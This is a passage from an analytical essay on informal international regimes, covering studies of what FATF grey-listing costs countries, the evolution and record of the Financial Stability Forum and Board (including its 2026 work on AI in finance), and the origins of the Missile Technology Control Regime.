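*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) is the best-known test of this account. Morse expects market enforcement to work where the body is a credible judge and the countries it judges compete for foreign money. The test uses quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which are what banks owe to parties in other countries. Morse compared each country's liabilities while it was on a list with its liabilities at other times, controlling for inflation, growth, debt and similar influences. Liabilities were about 14% lower during a listing, compared with a median fall of about 10% in the 2007–09 financial crisis.

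Morse also found that listing had significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. This finding is the stronger half of the case for the lists because it concerns a change in state behaviour, but it does not by itself establish that lost bank business caused the change. Governments might have acted from embarrassment, or from fear of losses that never came.

### How much a listing costs

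Later work has put the cost of a listing anywhere from very large to nothing measurable.

Collin and colleagues (2016) used monthly records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions. Countries on the grey list received 7 to 10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimate that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows, which include foreign investment and loans from abroad, by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That would be a severe shock to almost any economy. They used a machine-learning method to pick control variables from a long list, so that the researcher does not choose them by hand.

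Lagarda and Verastegui built on that method with more frequent data. They combined capital flows, foreign-exchange transactions and messages between banks for eighty-six countries, forty-five of which had spent time on the grey list. They first compared flows in a short window around each listing with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They then looked for a sudden drop in the quarter of publication, and found a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting, probably because a bank that has closed a correspondent account has to spend money to reopen it. Emerging and developing countries suffered most of the fall, especially those more open to trade and foreign capital.

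Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) reached the opposite conclusion after repeating Morse's analysis. Gaps in the data on control variables had shrunk Morse's sample from forty-seven countries to ten. Without the controls, the effect was much the same in those ten countries, but across all 135 countries with bank data it fell below 3% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lagarda and Verastegui cite this work as a reminder that results depend on the sample.

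They then extended the record of listings to 2020 and used a newer method designed for when countries enter the list at different times. Listing had no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

| Study | Data | Method | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly SWIFT payment records | Payments to and from listed countries | 7–10% fewer payments received |
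| Morse | Quarterly bank liabilities, 2010–15 | Each country compared with itself over time | About 14% lower liabilities |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | Capital flows | Machine-learning choice of controls | Inflows down 7.6% of GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) | Four kinds of flow, listings 2010–20 | Listed countries compared with never-listed ones, by date of listing | No significant effect |
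| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital, currency and bank-message data, 86 countries | Machine learning, plus a test for a sudden drop at publication | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A 7% fall in the number of payments could involve little money if most of the missing payments were small. Bank liabilities build up over years, so a modest fall in new business may hardly change them.

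The two percentages of GDP, however, can be compared directly, because a quarterly fall of 2.6% of quarterly GDP, if it lasts all year, is also 2.6% of annual GDP. Kida and Paetzold's estimate is therefore three to six times as large as Lagarda and Verastegui's. Weak countries tend to have other troubles around the time they are listed, and infrequent data make it harder to separate the effects of those troubles from the effect of the listing, which is one reason to trust the lower range more.

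Banks may pull back when a bad evaluation comes out, a year or more before the listing, and a study that measures only from the listing date will miss that part of the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui find slightly larger effects when they start from earlier announcements. But their test for a sudden drop assumes that nothing else affecting the country changed in the same quarter, and quarterly data provide few observations on either side of the date.

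Case-Ruchala and Nance's null result neither confirms nor rules out a large effect. Their final estimate for quarterly bank liabilities has a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, and Morse's 14% fall lies well within it. But they do show that Morse's figure rested on ten countries, so it is not a reliable estimate of the general effect of a listing.

Their interviews are harder to dismiss. They asked specialists at firms that help banks check their customers how banks decide. Banks have dozens or even hundreds of lists to consult, and the lists often conflict. Banks can also buy information about a particular client, which is more precise than a judgment about the client's whole country. Staff at these firms said the task force's lists carried no special weight in their software. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes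 a 107-question questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of the questions mentions the lists.

The evidence points to a moderate loss that falls mainly on poorer, open economies with few correspondent banks. A large bank may well ignore the list when assessing a multinational in Kuwait but use it as a reason to drop a small bank in Haiti. If so, an average over all listed countries would hide most of the damage.

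### A finance minister's calculation

On Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates, a grey listing would cost a state with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion between $325 million and $650 million in inflows every quarter. Over two years, the time Côte d'Ivoire spent on the list, the loss would total $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion. If 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned after delisting, the state would still be missing between $98 million and $390 million a quarter.

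Suppose that the necessary reforms, including extra prosecutors, bank supervisors and a proper company register, would cost $20 million a quarter. That is far less than the $325 million that fails to arrive, but the economy loses less than a dollar for each missing dollar, because loans have to be repaid and foreign investors take their profits home. The cost to the economy is the investment that does not happen and the higher price of borrowing elsewhere. If that cost is twenty cents for each missing dollar, the listing costs the economy $65 million to $130 million a quarter. If it is five cents, the listing costs $16 million to $33 million, which is much closer to the cost of the reforms and makes the minister's decision harder.

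The minister does not know which of these is right, or whether Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that the loss is close to nothing. Even so, a possible loss can be enough to justify reform. If reform costs $20 million and the loss would be $65 million, reform is worthwhile as long as the minister sees at least about a 31% chance that the penalty is real. If the loss would be $130 million, a chance of about 15% is enough. Waiting to find out is also risky, because recovery after delisting is only partial.

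Case-Ruchala and Nance call the result a "rational myth", a term from sociology for an arrangement that people accept because it looks rational and technical, without checking whether it works. Officials expect a listing to do harm, so they pass laws to avoid one, and those laws then look like proof of the harm. A government that reforms in time never learns how much harm a listing would have done. The consultants governments hire to prepare for evaluations have little reason to tell them the danger is small.

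This belief could fade as listed countries and their neighbours see what happens after a listing. Haiti and Cameroon have let all their deadlines pass, though lack of capacity may explain that better than indifference. The lists can do little where there is little foreign business left to lose, as in Iran, which has left most of its 2016 action plan undone, according to FIN-FSA. Yet Iran ratified two UN conventions that the task force had demanded, though with reservations that the task force considers far too broad, and it sent progress reports in January and September 2026. Even a state this isolated evidently sees some value in getting off the list.

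### Complaints about the lists

Critics complain that politics decides who goes on the lists. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and in 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that his government's efforts had kept it there. No G7 state has ever been on either list, and none of the task force's full member states is on one now. The task force responds that its triggers are numerical, its evaluations are public, and its own members come first in the order of priority for review. Türkiye, a member since 1991, was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa, also a member, was on it from 2023 to 2025.

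The defence is good for ordinary entry onto the lists but much weaker where discretion remains. Any delegation can nominate a country, and governments decide when a plan is complete and when slow progress deserves the blacklist. Consensus also protects well-connected countries, as Russia's escape from listing after its suspension shows. Someone could test whether politics distorts the results overall by comparing countries with similar evaluations to see whether the friends of large members were listed less often or removed sooner. Jaishankar's remark is evidence that governments try to influence the outcome, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate his success.

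A second group of critics, including Hülsse, says that the lists produce laws but little other change. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), as Lagarda and Verastegui report, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya and Vietnam all came off the grey list during the 2010s and are back on it today. Banks' compliance is also patchy. Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent banks requests for financial services from fictitious clients, worded to arouse suspicion of laundering, and found that mentioning the task force and its rules made no significant difference to the responses. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant.

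The task force has tried to meet this criticism by asking for results. Current action plans call for more investigations, prosecutions and seizures, and a country leaves the list only after assessors have visited to check that the reforms have started. Angola and the others were first listed largely because they lacked laws, while their present listings mostly concern how well the laws work, so their returns are weaker evidence against the lists than they seem. But because assessors check for the start of reforms, a government can produce a burst of prosecutions for their visit. The lists are probably much better at getting laws passed than at getting them used.

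The best-supported complaint is that the lists harm poor countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows fell mainly on emerging and developing economies, and they cite De Koker and colleagues (2023), who linked grey-listing to lower development aid and multilateral lending. Case-Ruchala and Nance found no reliable effect on World Bank aid, so the evidence is weaker for aid than for private money. Unlike rich states, poor ones often cannot hire the staff to finish an action plan.

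In October 2024 the task force changed its criteria in response. A country on the UN's list of least developed countries is no longer put under active review unless the task force agrees that it poses a significant risk, and it can have two years of observation instead of the usual one. FATF (2024) expected the changes to cut the number of low-capacity countries listed in the next round by up to half. It also argued that illicit money hurts the poorest countries most, since tax evasion and corruption take funds from schools and hospitals. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were put on the grey list under the old rules and are still on it.

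In *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, the institute's Tom Keatinge said the change should come with higher standards for the financial centres that still enable illicit flows. He has a point, because easing pressure on Haiti does nothing about the places where the stolen money ends up.

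The task force has little evidence that its lists reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their findings concern pressure on formal finance and are not evidence that money laundering fell. Some of the missing payments may have moved to informal dealers or to stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), where the authorities find them harder to see. In October 2026, four years after blacklisting Myanmar, the task force called on the country to deal with the extensive fraud and scams run from its territory. It also reported that North Korea, which has faced the task force's countermeasures for well over a decade, had increased its connections with the international financial system.

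A penalty should be judged by what it prevents, and after 25 years of listing countries the task force has far more to show in new laws than in recovered money. Defenders of the lists can fairly reply that nobody can measure laundered money well enough to know what would have happened without them. Bank records and suspicious transaction reports also help the police after a crime, even if they do not prevent it.

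## The Financial Stability Forum and the board that replaced it

Like the task force, the Financial Stability Forum began with the G7 and had no legal powers, but it never found a way to impose serious consequences for failure. In 2009 the G20 replaced it with the Financial Stability Board, which has more members, a written charter and compulsory peer reviews, but still no penalty of its own. Both bodies had the job of getting national authorities to notice dangers in the financial system early and agree on rules against them, so the 2009 change is a rough before-and-after test of institutional design.

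### The Forum as a club of clubs

After Mexico's crisis of 1994 and the East Asian crisis of 1997–98, the G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, how the world's financial regulators could work together better. Separate international committees already wrote rules for banks, securities markets, insurers and payment systems. According to *Governing Financial Stability* (Pagliari 2013), Tietmeyer reported that each committee could watch its own sector, but none had enough information to judge risks across all of them, which he called "macro-prudential" risks. In February 1999, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed his proposal for a forum, which first met in Washington that April, according to the Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB*.

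Daniel Drezner called the Forum a "club of clubs". It included representatives of the standard-setting committees, the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks. Each G7 country sent officials from its finance ministry, central bank and financial regulators. The Forum had fewer than ten staff, based at the BIS, and its first chairman, Andrew Crockett, was also the BIS's general manager.

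Mexico, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, where the crises had struck, had no seat on the Forum. Tietmeyer wanted a small membership so that the Forum could have a real exchange of views and act within a reasonable time, and Crockett thought the Forum might work better if its members were alike. Drezner argues instead that the G7 wanted to keep control of the agenda. The Forum later admitted Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. The main emerging economies could take part only in occasional working groups.

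The twelve key standards, which include the task force's Recommendations, were one of the Forum's main products. The Forum wanted every country to adopt them first, but it chose them all from standards written by other bodies. American officials in particular saw the Forum as a way to improve regulation in emerging economies.

The Forum left compliance checks to the IMF and the World Bank, whose reviews were voluntary. Governments could block publication of all or part of the results. Many emerging economies suppressed their reports or engaged in the mock compliance that Walter described. The United States, which had urged them to accept the reviews, refused to undergo one itself until 2008. The political economist Randall Germain, quoted by Pagliari, argued that the Forum could move "no farther or faster than its most powerful member states".

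At its first meeting the Forum also set up working groups on international capital flows, on hedge funds and other heavily indebted investors, and on offshore financial centres. In May 2000 the offshore work led to the Forum's one attempt at naming places, a list that sorted forty-two centres into three groups. It was based on a survey of supervisors about how well each centre regulated its firms and how readily it cooperated. The Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama were in the lowest group, and a month later all three were on the task force's first blacklist. But the Forum meant its list only to show the IMF which centres to assess first, and it attached no penalty. In 2005, after the IMF had assessed most of them, the Forum declared the list no longer operative.

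The Forum and the task force had much the same founders, and their lists named many of the same jurisdictions. But the Forum passed its list to a universal body and had no further leverage over the jurisdictions on it, whereas the task force removed a jurisdiction from its blacklist only once that jurisdiction had changed its laws.

### What the Forum discussed before 2008

The Forum's members met twice a year to compare concerns. Before the crisis they discussed signs of strain in the American housing market, the lack of rules for winding up a bank that operates in several countries, and the growth of off-balance-sheet vehicles, which banks used to hold loans outside their main accounts. All of these became major causes of the crisis or made it harder to contain. The member authorities changed little as a result of the discussions. One central bank governor who attended later said it had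 not always been clear how useful they were.

Some of the reasons lay in the Forum's design. Pagliari reports that the standard-setting committees were reluctant to give up any autonomy to it, and that the United States and others wanted a place for discussion rather than a body that acted. After the three working groups reported, the Forum stopped publishing its own studies of particular problems and mostly passed on the work of others. Most officials also shared the period's confidence in lightly regulated markets, and the Forum's secretariat, with fewer than ten people, was too small to change their minds.

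The Forum's standards and reviews were also aimed at countries such as Indonesia and Thailand, while the risks were building in New York and London. The American and British governments had the least reason to invite criticism. Officials who list risks twice a year will name many that never materialise, and historians remember the ones that did. Even so, the Forum had no procedure for requiring a particular regulator to respond to a concern.

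That changed quickly when markets seized up in the summer of 2007. The Forum met in September and created a small group of central bankers, regulators and heads of standard-setting committees. In April 2008 the group published sixty-seven recommendations on subjects from the American mortgage market to credit rating agencies. The Forum began giving deadlines to other standard-setters, national regulators and private firms. When the G20's leaders first met, in November 2008, their programme largely followed the Forum's.

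During those months the Forum still had its old members, a tiny staff and no charter, yet governments and committees that had ignored it for eight years began to take direction from it. The United States also stopped refusing to be reviewed. Fear probably contributed more than design to this first rise in influence.

### The G20's new Board

Emerging economies complained at the November 2008 summit that they had no say in the bodies that wrote financial rules, and the leaders agreed that the Forum "must expand urgently" to take them in. The G20 re-established it as the Financial Stability Board, with a wider mandate, in London in April 2009. Pagliari calls this partly paradoxical, since the Forum had achieved little before the crisis, which began in the countries that dominated the Forum.

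The Board added Spain and every G20 country that had been outside the Forum, bringing its membership to twenty-four countries and territories. Seats in the plenary depend on the size of a country's economy and financial markets. Pagliari reported in 2012 that the G7 countries and Brazil, Russia, India and China had three seats each, six others had two, and seven had one. The G7 thus held twenty-one of the fifty-two national seats, but the plenary decides by consensus, so seat numbers matter less than they would in a vote. Extra seats let a country send its finance minister's deputy, its central banker and its regulator to the same meeting.

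Members also took on duties that the Forum had never imposed. The charter, which G20 leaders endorsed in Pittsburgh in September 2009, requires members to implement the main international standards and undergo IMF and World Bank reviews. By January 2010 every member had completed a review or begun one. Members agreed to publish the IMF and World Bank's assessments of how well they observe the standards, whereas publication had been optional before.

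Members also agreed to review one another, which the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as an obligation of membership. A thematic review compares how all the members have carried out one reform. The first covered bankers' pay, and firms could complain through a special channel if they thought lax pay rules abroad put them at a disadvantage. A country review examines how one member has carried out many commitments. Mexico went first, in September 2010, and Italy, Spain, Australia, Canada and Switzerland followed within about a year. Experts from other members and international organisations do the work in continual discussion with the country. The Board relies on embarrassment and on members learning from each other to bring about change.

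The 2012 charter gave the Board an explicit role in writing standards where no other committee was responsible or where a problem crossed several sectors. The charter creates no legal obligations. In January 2013 the Board became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law. G20 leaders had asked for it to have legal personality and more financial independence, and becoming an association gave it legal personality without a treaty that parliaments would have had to ratify. The chair works part-time and is not paid by the Board. In its early years the Board had a staff of about twenty, mostly on short loan from central banks or the BIS, which continued to pay them.

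| Question | Forum, 1999–2009 | Board, since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | The G7, then five other financial centres | All G20 countries, the Forum's other members and Spain |
| Who checks performance? | The IMF and World Bank, if the country agreed | The same two, now as a duty, and other members through peer reviews |
| What follows failure? | Nothing | A published finding, but no penalty from the Board |
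| Who outside adopts the rules? | Emerging economies, often only on paper | Non-members, encouraged through six regional groups |
| What keeps the body alive? | The G7's interest and the BIS's hospitality | G20 requests, a charter, legal personality and BIS funding |

The Board did consider penalties for outsiders. The G20 leaders had asked in London for measures against "non-cooperative jurisdictions", and the Board prepared to publish the names of those that neither met the main standards nor cooperated with its evaluation. In its first review, the Board covered sixty-one jurisdictions and singled out only Venezuela and Gaddafi's Libya, mainly because they refused to engage. Both depended less on the goodwill of foreign bank regulators than Liechtenstein or the Bahamas did. The Board has used the threat of naming far less widely than the task force has used its lists.

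### Acting through other people's powers

The Board achieves nearly everything through other bodies' legal powers. Typically the G20 asks for work on a problem, the Board drafts recommendations or steers a specialist committee towards drafting them, and the G20's leaders or ministers endorse the result. National regulators then write it into their own rulebooks. The same regulators sit in the Board's plenary and on the specialist committees, so they are often adopting text they helped write.

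The yearly list of globally important banks is the best example. It grew out of public anger at governments that had rescued banks in 2008 because they were "too big to fail". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets bank standards, scores large banks on their size, their links with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace their services, how complex their business is and how much of it crosses borders. The Board consults the Committee and national authorities, then publishes a list of the thirty or so highest-scoring banks, grouped by score.

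Each group carries an extra capital requirement, starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets, which count a bank's loans and investments in proportion to their riskiness. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets needs an extra $10 billion of shareholders' money to absorb losses if it is in the lowest group, and $25 billion if it is in the 2.5% group. The Board also requires banks on its list to have enough capital and long-term debt to absorb losses if they fail, so that investors rather than taxpayers pay for the rescue. The Board's requirements do not bind banks directly, but a bank that ignores them will break the rules of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank or whichever authority licenses it.

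This list has a firmer basis than the task force's because its effect does not depend on how other banks react. A supervisor can check the capital requirement against a bank's accounts, and the list applies mostly to members' own banks. But the arrangement depends on a small number of very large firms that national authorities already license and inspect.

The regime's hardest test came in March 2023, when depositors fled Credit Suisse, which was on the list. The Swiss authorities had prepared to wind up the bank as the Board recommends, by imposing losses on its bondholders and keeping its vital functions going. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS, with emergency lending and a state guarantee. Switzerland had complied very well by the standards of this field, and the extra loss-absorbing resources did make the bank's collapse less dangerous, but its government still chose to improvise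 rather than follow the agreed plan.

The Board consults non-members through six Regional Consultative Groups, covering the Americas, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, an organisation of former Soviet republics. The groups began with sixty-five non-member countries and, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026), now reach about seventy other jurisdictions. A member and a non-member co-chair each group. The member co-chair takes the group's views to the plenary, and non-members can propose subjects for the plenary to discuss. Early meetings in Asia and Africa discussed local concerns, such as volatile flows of foreign capital and the development of domestic capital markets.

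The groups have no regional evaluations or lists like the task force's, so outsiders hear about the rules but face little pressure to apply them. The groups also have no vote on the standards. The Board seems to think they could do more. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Governance* page, the Board recently appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank, to advise on how the groups could contribute more to its work.

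### What members carried out

The best evidence on whether members keep their promises comes from the Board itself. In 2025 South Africa, which then held the G20's rotating presidency, asked for a review of fifteen years of monitoring, amid worries that governments' commitment was weakening. The Board appointed Randal Quarles, a former chair of the Board and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, to carry it out with officials from Saudi Arabia, Germany, Japan and the BIS. The Board called Quarles an external chair, and he promised a "balanced and independent review", according to its June announcement (Financial Stability Board, 2025). In practice the reviewers were insiders assessing their own institution, which makes the review's criticism more credible.

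The Financial Stability Board published its interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), that October. The table shows the status of the main reforms the report covers.

| Reform | Largely done | Still missing in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives traded privately between firms | Central clearing, and most other reforms | Use of the trading data that firms must report |
| Basel III bank capital and liquidity rules | Much of the framework | Full adoption, nearly two decades after the process began |
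| Winding up failing banks | Loss-absorbing requirements for the largest banks, cross-border crisis groups | Funding arrangements and some legal powers; readiness to impose losses on creditors |
| Pay in financial firms | Banks relatively advanced | Insurers and asset managers |
| Funds and other lenders outside banking | Significant progress | Rules for funds that promise quick withdrawals, and data on lending of securities |

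Quarles found much progress, but also a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". He stressed that the Board respects each country's right to decide when and how to act, but that its work depends on the expectation that members will carry out measures they all agreed to. He deliberately left the reasons for the delays for later.

Earlier statements were more positive. As a Federal Reserve official, Quarles said that all twenty-four of the Board's jurisdictions had put the fundamentals of Basel III in place, according to Mondaq's *FRB Vice Chair Randal Quarles Reviews FSB Activity*. This is compatible with the later statement, because the fundamentals are the early parts of Basel III and the delays mostly concern the final package of 2017, which limits how far banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. But the Board's record depends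 heavily on which parts of Basel III are counted, and on a simple yes-or-no count of adoption it would have received nearly full marks.

Reforms seem to have gone best where a few jurisdictions with large markets could settle the matter and each wanted the others to move at the same time. Derivatives dealing, for example, is concentrated in a handful of financial centres, and the countries that have not finished their reforms account for a small share of trading. Progress has been slower where a rule would cost a government money or strip its banks and funds of an advantage, as with the funding of bank rescues. This pattern does not establish a cause, and it has exceptions. The rules on loss-absorbing debt were adopted even though they were costly to very large banks.

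The Board's work on newer subjects has gone less well. In October 2025 it found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had applied its recommendations on crypto-assets and stablecoins (Financial Stability Board, *Implementation Monitoring*). In November 2026 it said that further progress on improving cross-border payments would depend on national authorities and private firms (Financial Stability Board, *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary*, 2026).

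The Board is still willing to embarrass powerful members through peer review. In October 2026 it published a review of public backstops, the arrangements by which a central bank or government lends to a failed bank so that it can keep operating while it is restructured. China and the EU were among those that received a failing grade, Wood (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an interview with the Board's secretary general, John Schindler, for the trade publication Risk.net. The Forum never produced a comparable review. But the review has no consequence beyond publication, and investors have not been seen to react to a poor grade as banks sometimes react to a grey listing.

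### Whether authority fell as the crisis receded

Singer argues that fear drives governments to agree on common regulatory rules, which implies that the Board's authority would shrink as memories of 2008 faded. The Quarles review is consistent with that. Implementation slowed even though the Board's membership, charter and duties have changed little since 2013, so its design alone cannot have been enough to sustain the pace.

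Progress may instead have slowed because governments did the easy parts first, an explanation the review does not rule out. The remaining items, such as money for bank rescues and rules for investment funds, would have been slow even in 2010. On this view, the slowdown reflects the difficulty of what is left more than any loss of respect for the Board.

The last part of Basel III helps separate the two, because governments had already agreed on it and most banks had years to prepare. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and had not adopted it when Quarles reported more than two years later. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own version by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about when the United States would act. The EU delayed part of its rules for a similar reason. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England,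 became the Board's chair in July 2025 and now signs its letters asking G20 governments to implement agreed reforms on time.

A British regulator's decision to wait for an American one fits Drezner's view that large markets decide the fate of a standard. The club agreed on the rule, but its biggest member hesitated, and others delayed rather than put their own banks at a disadvantage. The Board recorded each step in its reviews but had no way to change those incentives.

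American reluctance also predates the current slowdown. In the Forum's early years, Washington refused to have its own regulation reviewed and did not want the Forum to become active. It remains involved in the Board, however. An American led the review of implementation, and Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chairs the committee that oversees the Board's regulatory work. The United States also held the G20 presidency in 2026 and asked the Board for reports, but the kind of work it asks for has changed.

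Bailey's letter of October 2025 announced a shift from writing new policy to monitoring and helping with implementation (Financial Stability Board's summary of Bailey's letter, 2025). A month later he called on governments to "modernise and strengthen" financial regulation without compromising stability (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The Board then held a symposium on modernising rules and supervision, and its work for the American presidency included reports on the subject, as Wood describes in a second interview with Schindler. "Modernise" can mean repairing old rules or loosening them, and members probably interpret it differently.

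The Board published a second report from the Quarles review in October 2026 (Bank of Japan, *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について*, 2026). The report was meant to draw lessons from the record and recommend better ways of monitoring. Better monitoring would help governments that have lost track of their commitments, but it would do little about those that are deliberately delaying.

### A fourth pillar or a weak coordinator

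When the Board began, the US Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, described it as a "fourth pillar" of global economic governance beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Stephany Griffith-Jones, Eric Helleiner and Ngaire Woods questioned the label in the title of their 2010 essay collection, *The Financial Stability Board: An Effective Fourth Pillar of Global Economic Governance?* The case for the label is that the Board could set the agenda for the committees that write financial rules, which nobody had managed before. Pagliari notes that during the crisis the Board came to draft more standards and recommendations itself than the other standard-setting bodies did.

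Sceptics point to what the Board lacks. Pagliari compares its staff of about twenty with 2,400 at the IMF and 9,000 at the World Bank. The World Trade Organization, unlike the Board, has enforceable agreements. Helleiner, with Griffith-Jones and others, also doubted whether more than seventy participants could reach consensus on anything difficult. Manuela Moschella notes that the Board's plenary, unlike the IMF's board, has no weighted votes. Weighted votes let an institution act over a member's objections, whereas the Board must persuade every government. Shawn Donnelly finds it better at "communication, consensus-building, coordination" than at "handing out instructions". Its charter also forbids it to undermine the independence of the other standard-setters whose work it reviews.

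Helleiner proposed ways to address the complaint that most countries are still outside the Board. It could group countries into constituencies that share a seat, as the IMF does, or answer to a body with universal membership rather than to the G20. Members instead chose the regional groups, which did not reduce their influence.

The sceptics have the stronger argument on enforcement. The Board can persuade and publish but cannot impose penalties, and the implementation record since 2010 is roughly what one would expect from such a body. Their argument is weaker when they take the older institutions as the standard, because formal powers have not protected those institutions from their own members. The World Trade Organization lost its working appeals court in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The Board, which has no court, has lost influence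 more gradually. "Coordinator" describes its work accurately, but whether it is "weak" depends on the subject. It has been strong on capital for the largest banks, because national regulators had the necessary powers and wanted to use them.

### New work on artificial intelligence

The Board can take up new subjects with little formality. Its job includes looking for weak points in the financial system, and Pagliari quotes a clause in its charter that lets it take on any other task its members agree on. The Board can therefore study a new technology as long as it plausibly threatens financial stability.

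The Board assessed AI in finance in 2017, updated the assessment in 2024 and reported in October 2025 on how to monitor its adoption. In June 2026 it proposed twelve "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The first four cover governance, including who in a firm is responsible for AI and how the firm's board oversees it. The next six cover risks at each stage of developing and using a system, and the last two cover cyber-attacks, computer systems and dependence on outside suppliers. Bowman said that the final version would be a "US G20 deliverable". The Board issued it in the autumn, and Hodge (2026) reported on it for compliance staff in early November in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*.

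The Board says the practices are not an international standard, do not prescribe an approach and are not meant to influence firms' choice of technology, but it strongly encourages directors and senior managers to refer to them. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, says they are still likely to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators had already begun to expect. It advises firms to measure themselves against the list and to keep a central inventory of their AI systems. Law firms have a commercial interest in new compliance work, but the prediction is plausible, since the supervisors who will inspect the banks helped to write the practices.

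The practices do not address the newest danger, the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. In a letter of 28 August 2026 to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey warned that frontier models might "materially" change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes his reasoning that an attack could undermine confidence across the whole system because many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch after a serious attack.

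The Board's chair also went beyond finance, asking governments to take steps, as a priority, to support the safe release and deployment of AI models, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The Board itself said only that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

The board's usual method has limited reach over model developers. Central banks and financial regulators can order a bank to hold more capital or test the software it buys, but few of them have any say over when a developer releases a model. They can influence developers mainly by telling banks what to require in supplier contracts. A developer that also sells outside banking can refuse those terms, and a bank that wants the best model may then ask its supervisor for an exception.

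## The Missile Technology Control Regime: a G7 club for a military technology

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among governments to restrict exports of missiles, drones and the parts for them. The G7 states announced it in April 1987, two years before they created the task force. Banks do much of the enforcing for the task force, and national supervisors do it for the Financial Stability Board, but the MTCR has neither. Market enforcement plays little part because the buyers are mostly governments, which will often pay extra for a weapon they want.

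### From secret talks to a two-part list

During the 1970s the Soviet Union sold Scud missiles, with a range of 280 km, to several Arab states, while Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India worked on their own rockets. These programmes relied on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries, often sold as civilian goods, as Bowen explained in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997). In November 1982 the Reagan administration decided to restrict such exports and to persuade the other main suppliers to do the same.

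The G7 governments began negotiating in secret in 1983. Space rockets were contentious because they use virtually the same technology as ballistic missiles. The Americans needed about eighteen months to persuade the other six governments that the controls had to cover both.

The seven left out the Soviet Union, the largest seller of complete missiles. American officials said it was simpler to start with close allies. Bowen thinks it more likely that Washington expected Moscow to be hostile to the regime, because missile exports brought the Soviets money and influence. China was also outside the regime, and in March 1988 the world learned that it had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km.

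The members set the threshold at 500 kg carried over 300 km. Bowen traces the weight to the lightest crude nuclear warhead and the distance to the size of the Middle East's likely battlefields. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the distance to the Scud's performance. According to the Arms Control Association, a country's first nuclear weapon would probably have weighed closer to 1,000 kg, so the weight limit was cautious.

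| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Complete rockets and drones above the threshold; their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets; the factories that make them | Parts, materials and equipment with civil and military uses; complete systems that can fly 300 km with any payload |
| How members treat an export | A strong presumption of refusal, whatever the purpose; no export of factories at all | Case by case, with a strong presumption of refusal if the item seems meant for weapons of mass destruction |

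In 1992 members widened the regime's aim to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. In 2003 they agreed that every member must be able to stop exports of unlisted items that might end up in missiles for delivering these weapons.

### What happens when a firm applies to export

Suppose a German company wants to sell a machine for mixing rocket propellant to a foreign space agency. It applies for a licence under German law, because the regime issues none. Officials find that the machine is listed in Category II and weigh six factors, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk of terrorists obtaining the machine. If the machine could contribute to a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must promise that the buyer will use it only for the stated purpose and that nobody will modify, copy or resell it without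 German consent.

A rocket stage is in Category I, so the officials start with a presumption that they will refuse the sale. They may approve it only on "rare occasions". The buyer's government must then give a binding undertaking, and Germany must take responsibility for how the buyer uses the item.

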